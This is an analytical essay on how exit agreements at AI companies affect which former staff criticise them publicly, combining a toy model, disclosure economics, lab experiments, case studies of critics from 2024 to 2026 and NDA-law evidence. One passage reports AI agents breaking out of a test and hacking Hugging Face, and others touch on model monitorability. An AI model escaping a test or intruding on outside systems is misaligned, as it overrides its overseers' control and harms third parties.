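How much a clause changes what people do is also uncertain. Barnes wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that worry about financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She thought signing had probably had some effect, but mainly because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

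Barnes named three bigger obstacles to criticism on safety grounds than non-disparagement clauses: confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power, and many researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than advocates. She meant informal power to cover anything from a company becoming less keen on joint research to its firing a critic's colleagues. None of these depends on a non-disparagement clause, so if Barnes is right, abolishing the clauses would bring out little new criticism. Her situation is unusual because METR needs the companies' trust to do its work, but she wrote that many researchers and company employees had felt restricted too.

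The non-disparagement clause could forbid even an opinion stated without supporting facts, such as "I no longer trust the people in charge", which reveals no secret. Her point about confidentiality, that the clause matters only for criticism based on public information, therefore goes slightly too far.

Another commenter guessed that many former employees who went on to leadership positions had been prepared to ignore the clause or had forgotten about it. A reply pointed out that outsiders can hardly check this from a person's silence. One participant suggested that good evidence would be a case where someone in a position of trust said something bland about OpenAI and later turned out to have probably known something bad that the non-disparagement clause, not ordinary confidentiality, had kept them from saying.

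The premise about anger is also doubtful. Someone who has just lost her job may need severance pay more than a colleague who is leaving for a rival, and a company may watch a hostile former employee more closely. People can also be willing to lose money for reasons other than anger. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth before he knew what he would want to say. A high cost may favour people with strong principles, or with enough savings to bear the loss, as much as people with a grudge.

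### When a person speaks

In a simple model, a person speaks when the value of speaking, *v*, exceeds its cost, *c*. The value includes whatever matters to her, such as warning the public, easing her conscience or getting back at a manager. It can be measured as the most money she would give up to speak. The cost includes her time, strained friendships, lost job prospects and any legal risk.

Suppose speaking would cost Lena $50,000 in time and goodwill even if she had signed nothing. If she is bound by an agreement, a 10% risk to her equity adds an expected $375,000, for a total of $425,000.

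The contract silences only critics who value speaking at between $50,000 and $425,000. A critic who values it at $20,000 would have stayed quiet anyway, and one who values it at $1 million still speaks. If the silenced critics resembled those who still speak, the public would hear fewer voices but a similar mix. If they are mostly people who left on good terms, the mix changes too.

### A hundred leavers

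In a hypothetical example, 100 people leave an AI company. Sixty have no serious criticism of it and say nothing. The other 40 have a serious criticism; 10 of them left on bad terms and 30 on good terms. The 10 who left on bad terms are more willing to speak, and the contract deters them less.

| | Left on bad terms | Left on good terms | Total | Share from bad exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a serious criticism | 10 | 30 | 40 | 25% |
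| Speak if nobody is bound | 5 (50%) | 6 (20%) | 11 | 45% |
| Speak if everyone is bound | 4 (40%) | 0.9 (3%) | 4.9 | 82% |

The contract silences the critics who, in the cost model, value speaking at more than $50,000 but less than $425,000. There are about six of them, and five left on good terms.

Contracts cause only part of the skew. People who left on bad terms make up 25% of the critics, but even when nobody is bound by a contract, they make up 45% of the speakers, because anger makes people more willing to speak. The contract raises their share of speakers to 82%.

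The averages also don't show how much depends on chance. If each of the 30 critics who left on good terms has a 3% chance of speaking, independently of the others, there is a 40% chance that none of them speaks. The public would then hear only from people who left on bad terms. Without contracts, the chance that all 30 stay silent is about one in 800.

A skewed group of speakers can still give an accurate picture of the company. Some people leave on bad terms because they objected to a reckless decision, and they may have seen more of the problem than colleagues who left happily. If people value speaking more when they have seen something more serious, a high cost deters those with minor complaints, and the few critics who still speak have the most important things to report. The example omits this possibility because it counts every serious criticism equally.

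### When the distortion vanishes or reverses

The 82% figure depends heavily on how much the contract deters people who left on bad terms. The next table varies only that assumption and keeps the 3% rate for bound critics who left on good terms.

| Bound critics from bad exits who speak | Total who speak | Share from bad exits |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.9 | 82% |
| 7.5% | 1.65 | 45% |
| 3% | 1.2 | 25% |
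| 1% | 1.0 | 10% |

If 7.5% of the people who left on bad terms speak, the contract has silenced 85% of the would-be speakers in each group, so the mix of speakers is the same as it would be without contracts. If only 3% speak, their share of the speakers matches their share of everyone who left. If 1% speak, they are underrepresented, which could happen if the company threatened to sue hostile leavers and ignored the rest.

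The mix also depends on whom the company asks to sign. Suppose it puts the clause only in severance agreements, and only people who leave on bad terms receive one. Four of those people speak, as do six of the unbound critics who left on good terms, so 40% of the speakers come from bad exits. That is closer to the true share of 25% than the 45% that would come from bad exits without any contracts. Anthropic's severance clauses may have worked somewhat like this. OpenAI also asked people who resigned on good terms to sign its exit agreement, so that agreement was much more likely to skew the record towards bad exits.

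### What silence reveals

Readers also draw conclusions from silence, and economists have worked out when they should. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number, and the seller cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Sellers therefore gain nothing by hiding the number, a result economists call unravelling.

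*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any withheld facts are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. The result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect withholding.

Those conditions nearly hold when someone asks an AI company whether its exit agreement contains a non-disparagement clause. The company knows the answer and could easily prove it by publishing the form. A refusal is some evidence that the form contains something the company would rather not show, although its lawyers may decline to discuss any contract.

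Real audiences may be too trusting when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders withheld.

If speaking carried no penalty and every former employee with a serious criticism wanted to share it, a former employee's silence would be good news about the company, because it would mean she had no serious criticism.

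A cost of speaking weakens inferences from silence. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples, and revealing the number costs the seller the price of 10 apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples then stay silent, and buyers value their boxes at 10 apples, the average for that group. A seller with exactly 20 gains nothing by revealing the number, because the cost reduces the proceeds to the same 10 apples' worth. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces this result to work by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in the early 1980s.

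Silence also reveals less when the silent party may have been unable to speak. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asked why managers withhold news that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes one of Dye's scenarios, a manager may have no evidence and cannot prove this, so a manager with bad evidence can pretend to have none.

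In the apple example, this means that some sellers do not know how many apples they have. If the chance of this is 10%, buyers value a silent box at about 24 apples instead of none, and informed sellers with fewer than 24 hide among the ignorant ones. If the chance is 50%, a silent box is worth about 41. These figures solve the equation

*q*(50 − *t*) = (1 − *q*)*t*²/200

where *q* is the chance that the seller does not know the number and *t* is the value of a silent box. On the left, the ignorant sellers' boxes, which hold 50 apples on average, pull the value of silence up. On the right, the poor boxes that informed sellers are hiding pull it down.

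A former employee whose contract bars her from speaking is like the ignorant seller, because she would stay silent whether or not she had a criticism.

Most contracts make speaking expensive but not impossible. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models this case by giving each sender a disclosure cost that the audience cannot see. If everyone has the same cost, the model reduces to the one in which revealing the number always costs 10 apples. If the cost is either zero or infinite, it reduces to Dye's model. The general version fits former employees well, because one may be free to speak, another may risk $375,000 and a third may have sold all her equity, and readers often don't know which is which.

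Bertomeu and colleagues also estimated their model on managers' earnings forecasts and found that disclosure costs were high on average and varied a lot. The forecasts included many negative surprises, which the classical models rule out. This evidence applies only loosely to people who leave AI companies, because the managers in the model want a higher share price, whereas someone who leaves may want to inform people, settle a score or be left alone.

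In the 100-leaver example, the chance that a given leaver holds a serious criticism is 40% before anyone has spoken. If nobody is bound, 89 people stay silent and 29 of them are critics, so a silent leaver has a 33% chance of being a critic. If everyone is bound, about 95 stay silent and about 35 of them are critics, so the chance is 37%. If half of each group is bound and a reader does not know which half, the chance is about 35%.

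So a former employee's silence lowers the chance that they have a serious criticism by about seven percentage points without contracts and by about three with them. The contracts make silence less than half as informative, but it was weak evidence to begin with, because 29 of the 40 critics would have kept quiet anyway. Readers would be wrong to take silence as a sign of contentment in either case.

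### Whether readers correct for the missing critics

Readers could in principle use the critics they hear to estimate how many they don't. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, tested whether people make this kind of correction. Each student in their experiment had a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and showed the student every red ball it drew but only a tenth of the blue ones. The student then guessed how many red balls the urn held.

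The students saw far too many red balls, so anyone who took the sample at face value would tend to guess 60. Students who knew the exact rule guessed 60 in 31% of cases, close to the correct one-third. Students who knew only that some draws were missing guessed 60 in 53% of cases, and those given no warning did so in 57%, so the warning barely helped. Students who did not know the rule were as confident as those who did.

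Before May 2024, most readers were like the students who got no warning, because OpenAI's agreement was secret. Since then, they have known that contracts silence some people, but they usually don't know which people or how strongly. The experiment suggests that such vague knowledge doesn't help much.

Knowing the rule may not be enough either. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) describes an experiment in which a computer chose which numbers to show participants partly based on their first guesses. Participants had to pass a test on how this worked before they could start. Many still averaged the numbers on the screen and ignored the rest, while many others fully corrected for the missing numbers. Participants neglected the missing numbers more when the task was more complicated, which may explain why the students with the simpler urn problem did better. In *Everyday Econometricians*,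 Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) also found strong evidence that people neglect missing data, in an investment game where they learned from others' outcomes.

Enke's results also give the best reason to think readers can partly correct for missing accounts. An on-screen reminder to think about the unseen numbers cut participants' neglect of them by about half. A journalist who notes that most former employees have not spoken, and that some may be bound by agreements, gives readers a similar reminder. People who follow AI companies closely may not need one. They also have more time to think than students in a laboratory, and more reason to get the answer right.

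But a careful reader of the AI record has a harder task than the students did, because nobody has published how often bound critics of AI companies speak. Even an expert would have to guess. In the 100-leaver example, a reader who knew that 3% of bound critics from good exits speak could count each speaker as about 33 critics. If the true rate were 2%, each would represent 50, and if it were 6%, about 17.

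Readers may also correct in the wrong direction by dismissing critics who left on bad terms as bitter. In the example, such a reader would still hear six critics if nobody were bound by an agreement. If everyone were bound, they would usually hear one at most, and often none, and might conclude that the company had hardly any credible critics when it had 40.

### Selection of people and selection of content

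A non-disparagement clause affects which people speak, while a confidentiality agreement also affects what they can say. Even if none of the 100 leavers had signed a non-disparagement clause, nearly all would have signed a confidentiality agreement on joining. Suppose three-quarters of the serious criticisms rest on internal facts. About eight of the 11 people who speak would then have to leave those facts out or risk breaching the agreement. If they left them out, the public would hear 11 opinions but the full reasons for only about three.

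Being unable to share details also discourages some people from speaking at all, because a judgment without details persuades fewer listeners. In the cost model, the confidentiality agreement lowers the value of speaking as well as raising its cost, so it may silence someone who would have accepted the risk if she could have given the details.

Disclosure theory also covers partial accounts. In a second version of Milgrom's sales problem, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman reports only the most favourable. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* gives the example of a trader who hides poor returns by pretending to have a shorter record.

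An AI company can select facts in a similar way because it is allowed to publish its own secrets. It could announce that it delayed one launch for more testing and not mention that it refused to delay another. Lena is not allowed to reveal either decision without permission, and the company has an obvious reason to prefer releasing flattering facts.

A more representative group of speakers would not solve this problem. If all 40 critics spoke but none could give internal details, readers would know how common serious criticism was but could not judge whether it was justified. One angry former employee with documents might tell them more, because other people can check the documents whatever her motives are.

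## Who has spoken publicly since 2024, and on what terms they left

The 100-leaver example used invented rates, but most of the real critics used their own names, so outsiders can check how well they fit the claim that public critics mostly left on bad terms or gave up money to speak. For each person, it helps to know whether they resigned or were dismissed, what money they gave up, whether a contract bound them when they spoke, and how specific their criticism was.

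### Four departures from OpenAI in early 2024

Fortune (2024) reported that Leike's first public words on leaving OpenAI were "I resigned". On 17 May, the day after his last day at the company, he gave his reasons on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that he loved his team. He did not name any executive or product launch.

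Leike posted this on the day of Piper's first report, when leavers who refused to sign the exit agreement could still lose all their vested equity. It is not publicly known whether he had signed. He may have posted before signing, since the agreement restricted only what people said afterwards, but he couldn't have been sure how OpenAI would react. Altman withdrew the threat to equity the next day. Sutskever, who left the same week, was much warmer about the company. He expected OpenAI to build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", according to a second Fortune article (2024).

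William Saunders, who had worked on Leike's team, resigned in February 2024. He announced this on an online forum and answered "no comment" when someone asked why he had quit. That September he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions on its own about AGI. He also said that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the company's controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

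Between Saunders's two statements, OpenAI released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. Given the timing, the non-disparagement clause may have kept him quiet earlier, but by September he had also joined a group of like-minded former colleagues, and the Senate had asked to hear from him. The release can't fully explain his testimony, because he discussed internal security weaknesses and OpenAI had kept its confidentiality agreements in force.

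Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, gave notice on 14 May 2024, a few hours before she heard that Leike and Sutskever were leaving. The following week she wrote on X that she shared their concerns and had others of her own, and she called for better decision-making, accountability, transparency and enforcement of policies. She gave no examples. Her confidentiality agreement might be the reason, but a non-disparagement clause can't be, because she was never bound by the exit agreement.

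OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of Leike's team, in April 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, citing The Information, reported that the company accused him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking confidential information. In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI protected its secrets poorly against foreign spies, and had shared it with the board after a major security incident. He said that human resources gave him a formal warning for sharing it, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again.

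Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI later denied that the security concerns he raised had led to his dismissal.

Aschenbrenner had nearly $1 million of equity that was about to vest. He said OpenAI offered to let him keep it if he signed the exit papers, and that he refused. His choice was closer to turning down severance than to Kokotajlo's, because Kokotajlo risked equity he had already earned, while Aschenbrenner would have lost his anyway without the offer. He fits the claim in both respects, since he left on bad terms and gave up money to stay free to speak. His allegations are among the most specific from any former employee.

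### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI began releasing former employees from non-disparagement agreements, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism over risks, and to stop punishing critics through their vested equity. They also asked companies to support open criticism and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Their most contested request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

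Six of the 13 signed anonymously: all four current OpenAI employees and two of the seven former ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. He said he had nothing in particular to warn about at DeepMind or at Anthropic, where he had previously worked.

The four current OpenAI employees who signed anonymously could still lose their jobs and unvested equity. The exit agreement can't explain their anonymity, because they had not left. It is less clear why the two former employees stayed anonymous. They may have been among the few people OpenAI had not released, or they may have feared for their shares or careers. The signers wrote that some of them feared "various forms of retaliation".

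Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the request about confidential information. He thought granting it would let safety staff reveal secrets whenever they judged it right, so product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. He also argued that AI companies had always let staff voice worries about AI's risks in public, as long as they kept confidences. If he is right, the public was already hearing employees' general fears but lacked internal facts.

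### Leaving amicably and criticising later

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024 after six years. He wrote in his farewell post that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial. He left partly because he wanted more freedom to publish, and on good enough terms that OpenAI offered his next project funding and early access to its models.

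The following March, Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2, a language model it had released in stages in 2019 because of worries about misuse. A new OpenAI document seemed to treat that caution as excessive. Brundage, who had worked on the release, thought the caution was justified given what people knew then. He had been at the company long enough to vest a good deal of equity, and there is no sign that he gave any up.

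Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in November 2024 after four years. He announced his departure on X in January 2025, writing that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". In a New York Times essay in October 2025, he described a problem with erotic content that his product safety team had discovered in 2021, and argued that the public should not simply trust OpenAI's assurance that it could now allow such content safely.

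In April 2025, Adler, Krueger, Saunders, Hilton and Kokotajlo were among 12 former employees who filed a court brief opposing OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Only some of them had signed the exit agreement.

Brundage and Adler both resigned, stayed on reasonable terms with OpenAI, and still criticised it by name. However, they left after the company had dropped its standard non-disparagement clause. In the 100-leaver example, critics who left on good terms are the ones who start speaking when nobody is bound by such a clause. Brundage and Adler are good evidence that these critics exist, but not that they would have spoken under the old agreement.

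### The July 2026 letter from serving staff

The largest public statement by AI company employees came from current employees. In July 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow that development. By early August, the software developer Simon Willison had reported 1,324 signatures.

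The researcher Andrew Trask compared an early count of signatures with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn. thezvi quotes his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

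In June 2024, no current OpenAI employee signed the "Right to Warn" letter by name. Two years later, hundreds of current employees signed a public warning about the technology they were building, although they still had confidentiality agreements and many presumably had unvested equity to lose. This is evidence against the view that AI companies have frightened their staff out of discussing the dangers of AI.

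But signing the 2026 letter was much safer. The signers made a request of the government, not their employers, and accused no company of anything. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers, so a junior researcher at either company who signed was agreeing with her bosses. Altman had also said on a podcast that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

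Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that companies had to coordinate to slow down. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. These opinions concern the whole industry, though. Nobody used the letter to reveal that their own managers had cut a safety test short, which is the kind of criticism that the contracts restrict most.

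### The resignations of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a series of posts on X, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", MPR News reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight.

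According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He lost the equity because he left early, not because he criticised the company. An employee with a $6 million grant that vested over four years, with a six-month cliff, would lose the first $750,000 by leaving after four months, whether they then criticised the company or thanked it.

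Giving up his Anthropic equity may still have made Coxon more believable. Warnings about powerful AI are often suspected of being marketing, but he said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, which gave him a financial reason to criticise Anthropic and spare OpenAI, but he criticised both companies.

His criticism was sweeping but not very specific. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would later force companies to cut corners in overseeing their models. He also thought people at Anthropic were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI and China, and that this fear helped them justify pressing ahead.

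People still at Anthropic largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Hubinger's reply shows that severe public criticism can come from a senior current employee as well as from unhappy leavers, even when the company is about to sell its shares to the public. But because Amodei broadly agreed, this was probably one of the safer criticisms to make at Anthropic.

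Days later, Joe Benton left Anthropic, where he had led a safety research team, and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind, where he had worked on AI safety. Both went to METR. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that they planned to investigate incidents in which AI systems stray from human instructions. Both warned that AI was advancing faster than the safeguards around it and wanted companies to be more open about such incidents.

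The terms on which Benton and Engels left are not publicly known. Their new jobs gave them a reason to speak carefully, since METR depends on AI companies for access to models and records. They may also have had to consider their shares. Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators would require Benton to give up any stake in the company before assessing it, which would remove one reason for him to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

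### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three researchers that autumn: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

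The news broke on 1 October. A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, along with individual statements on X.

Korbak said OpenAI told him in a meeting, but never in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter, the three wrote that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

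Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. He denied leaking any. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models "monitorable", meaning people can follow a model's written reasoning and spot signs of bad behaviour. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

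OpenAI told Wang it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. She said the executive's messages appeared in her inbox, where she could not easily tell them apart from her own, and that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

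The three also denied giving The Information material for an article about less monitorable model designs. They wrote that they had no reason to, because the article had undermined their own work. They had also heard a rumour about a memo shared at board level, but OpenAI had never raised it with them.

OpenAI disputed their account. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss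 people for raising concerns. Nolan, citing Bloomberg, reports that some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

Korbak and Balesni agree that they worked closely with outsiders, and Wang agrees that she opened an executive's email. The dispute is mostly about whether this broke the rules and whether OpenAI would have dismissed them for it if they had not worked on safety. OpenAI says its rules are clear, but the researchers say the rules were still changing. OpenAI has not published the violations it says it found, perhaps for good reasons such as protecting the information involved, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

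The researchers credited Wang with coining "pacing", the term behind the July letter, which 394 OpenAI employees had signed and the company had endorsed. This counts somewhat against the theory that OpenAI was punishing general advocacy for safety. But OpenAI could support slowing down and still resent staff who worked too freely with METR. Wang's own explanation concerns a faulty email setting, so her case supports that possibility less than Korbak's does.

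All three clearly left on bad terms, but their letter was not vindictive. They counted the Hugging Face investigation and OpenAI's work with outside auditors that summer among their proudest achievements. They asked the company to keep its promise to give outside evaluators more access, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules for working with safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. They did not mention equity, severance or exit papers in the letter, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI asked them to sign anything.

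The dismissals also suggest why people who leave on bad terms speak more often, even without any contract. OpenAI had told the press that the three had broken its trust, so they had reputations to defend, whereas someone who resigns quietly has no accusation to answer.

### The cases side by side

The table lists the individual critics, including Kokotajlo, in the order they left. All of them presumably still had confidentiality obligations when they spoke, so the contract status column covers only promises not to criticise.

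| Person and company | How they left | Money given up | Contract status when speaking | What they alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders, OpenAI | Resigned, February 2024 | None known | Unknown at first; most signers free by the time he testified | Specific: engineers could have stolen GPT-4 |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Resigned, April 2024 | Risked his vested equity | Never bound | Mostly general: OpenAI would not handle AGI responsibly |
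| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Dismissed, April 2024 | Refused nearly $1 million of unvested equity | Not bound, by his account | Specific: weak security, and punishment for reporting it |
| Leike, OpenAI | Resigned, May 2024 | None known | Unknown | Partly specific: too little computing power for safety research |
| Krueger, OpenAI | Resigned, May 2024 | None known | Never bound | General: weak accountability and transparency |
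| Brundage, OpenAI | Resigned, October 2024 | None known | Probably not bound | General at first, then specific about GPT-2 |
| Adler, OpenAI | Resigned, November 2024 | None known | Probably not bound | General at first, then specific about erotic content |
| Coxon, Anthropic | Resigned, September 2026 | Unvested equity, lost by leaving early | Unknown | General: both companies are racing recklessly |
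| Benton, Anthropic | Resigned, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | General: safeguards are falling behind |
| Engels, Google DeepMind | Resigned, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | General: safeguards are falling behind |
| Balesni, Korbak and Wang, OpenAI | Dismissed, autumn 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Specific about their dismissals, general about monitoring models |

These cases rule out the strongest version of the claim. Nine of the 13 people resigned, but only Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner are known to have turned down money to stay free to speak. Both left in April 2024, while OpenAI was still using its old exit agreement. None of the eight who left after May 2024 is known to have done the same. This timing is what we would expect if OpenAI's terms, rather than the critics' temperaments, had forced the choice.

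Four of the 13 people (31%) left on bad terms if that means only being dismissed by the company. The share rises to nine of 13 (69%) if it also includes resigning because of lost confidence in how a company was behaving, as Saunders, Kokotajlo, Leike, Krueger and Coxon did. The broader definition is partly circular, because resigning over a company's conduct is itself a way of criticising it.

Neither figure shows that dismissed people are overrepresented, because the table lists only people who spoke. They would be overrepresented threefold if they made up 10% of all leavers with serious criticisms, but not at all if they made up 31%. The table is also more likely to include people whom journalists noticed, and three of its four dismissals come from a single dispute.

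A better test would start with everyone who left a team and then check who spoke, which is roughly possible for one small group. Seven safety researchers are known to have left OpenAI in the six months to mid-May 2024: Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Saunders, Kokotajlo and Ryan Lowe. Leike, Aschenbrenner, Saunders and Kokotajlo later criticised the company publicly. The other three are not known to have volunteered any public criticism.

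| | Left | Criticised OpenAI publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| Dismissed | 2 | 1 (50%) |
| Total | 7 | 4 (57%) |

In this group, the people OpenAI dismissed were no more likely to speak than those who resigned. Aschenbrenner and Izmailov lost their jobs at about the same time over similar accusations, and only Aschenbrenner became a prominent critic. But this result depends on one person, because the rate for dismissed people would have been 100% if Izmailov had spoken too.

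The figures for money fit the claim better. Two of the four critics had refused the exit agreement at a financial cost. None of the three quiet leavers is known to have done so, although someone who refused quietly might never have mentioned it. This doesn't show that giving up money made people more critical, since Kokotajlo refused to sign because he already wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI. It also doesn't show what the quiet leavers thought. In August, Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo could only guess why the other safety researchers had left, though he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it.

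## How much of the silence the contracts explain

Three of the seven safety researchers who left OpenAI in the six months to mid-May 2024 are not known to have criticised it. A contract may have kept them quiet, or they may have had nothing they wanted to say in public. One way to find out would be to release some people from their contracts, change nothing else, and see whether they spoke publicly. Nobody has done this with AI researchers, but three US states came close for whole workforces when they restricted NDAs while most other states did not.

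### Evidence from laws that narrowed NDAs

California and New Jersey barred employers in 2019 from using employment contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment, and Illinois did the same in 2020. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) examines what happened next on Glassdoor, a website where workers anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars. Its main estimate uses about 3.7 million reviews from January 2015 to June 2021.

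The economists compared industries within each state. Comparing only reviews from before and after the laws would have been misleading, because the same states also raised their minimum wages and passed other rules meant to improve workplaces. In a survey of 33,000 workers, 70% of those in professional, scientific and technical services had an NDA, against 41% in construction. A restriction on NDAs should therefore have a larger effect on reviews in the first industry, whereas a rule that improved every workplace in California would raise ratings in both.

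They then allowed for national trends, using a method called triple differences. Suppose that in California, ratings fell by 0.10 stars more in professional services than in construction, and that in states without a law like California's, they fell by 0.02 stars more. The estimated effect of the California law would be the remaining 0.08 stars.

For an industry where about 60% of workers have an NDA, which is roughly the average, the estimates work out as follows.

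| | Sample average | Estimated effect of the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 3.48 stars | Down 0.16 stars |
| Five-star reviews | 32.3% | Down 4.7 percentage points |
| One-star reviews | 14.3% | Up 2.3 points |
| Reviews mentioning harassment or similar abuse | 1.9% | Up 0.4 points |
| Reviews of one to three stars that hide the writer's job title | 16.0% | Down 3.6 points |

The fall in ratings is about 5%. The study's 2026 journal version reports slightly larger effects, and the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports a fall of about 6%.

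These effects are real but modest. Mentions of harassment rose by more than a fifth, or about four extra reviews in every thousand. The evidence that reviews became harsher is stronger than the evidence that more people wrote them, because the study's estimates of the number of reviews are imprecise. Ratings fell by about 11% among people who posted more than one review, so some workers who were already posting reviews had probably been holding back criticism.

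The study's data cannot separate the effects of confidentiality agreements from those of non-disparagement clauses. The laws also banned retaliation, so some reviewers may have become bolder because they were less afraid of losing their jobs. News coverage of NDAs peaked shortly before the laws took effect and accounts for 20–30% of the changes in ratings and in hidden job titles. Sockin and colleagues also reassigned the laws to randomly chosen states 500 times. About 5% of these reassignments produced a larger fall in ratings than the real laws did, so chance is an unlikely but not negligible explanation.

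Later research on the same laws supports the same conclusion. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, counted business-press articles about 2,293 listed companies. After the laws, companies based in the three states received about 0.24 more articles per quarter than they otherwise would have, compared with an average of 3.9. The added coverage was mostly negative, and journalists cited employees or anonymous sources more often. Coverage of earnings and other financial matters did not change, which is consistent with the laws having caused the increase, because they left business secrets protected.

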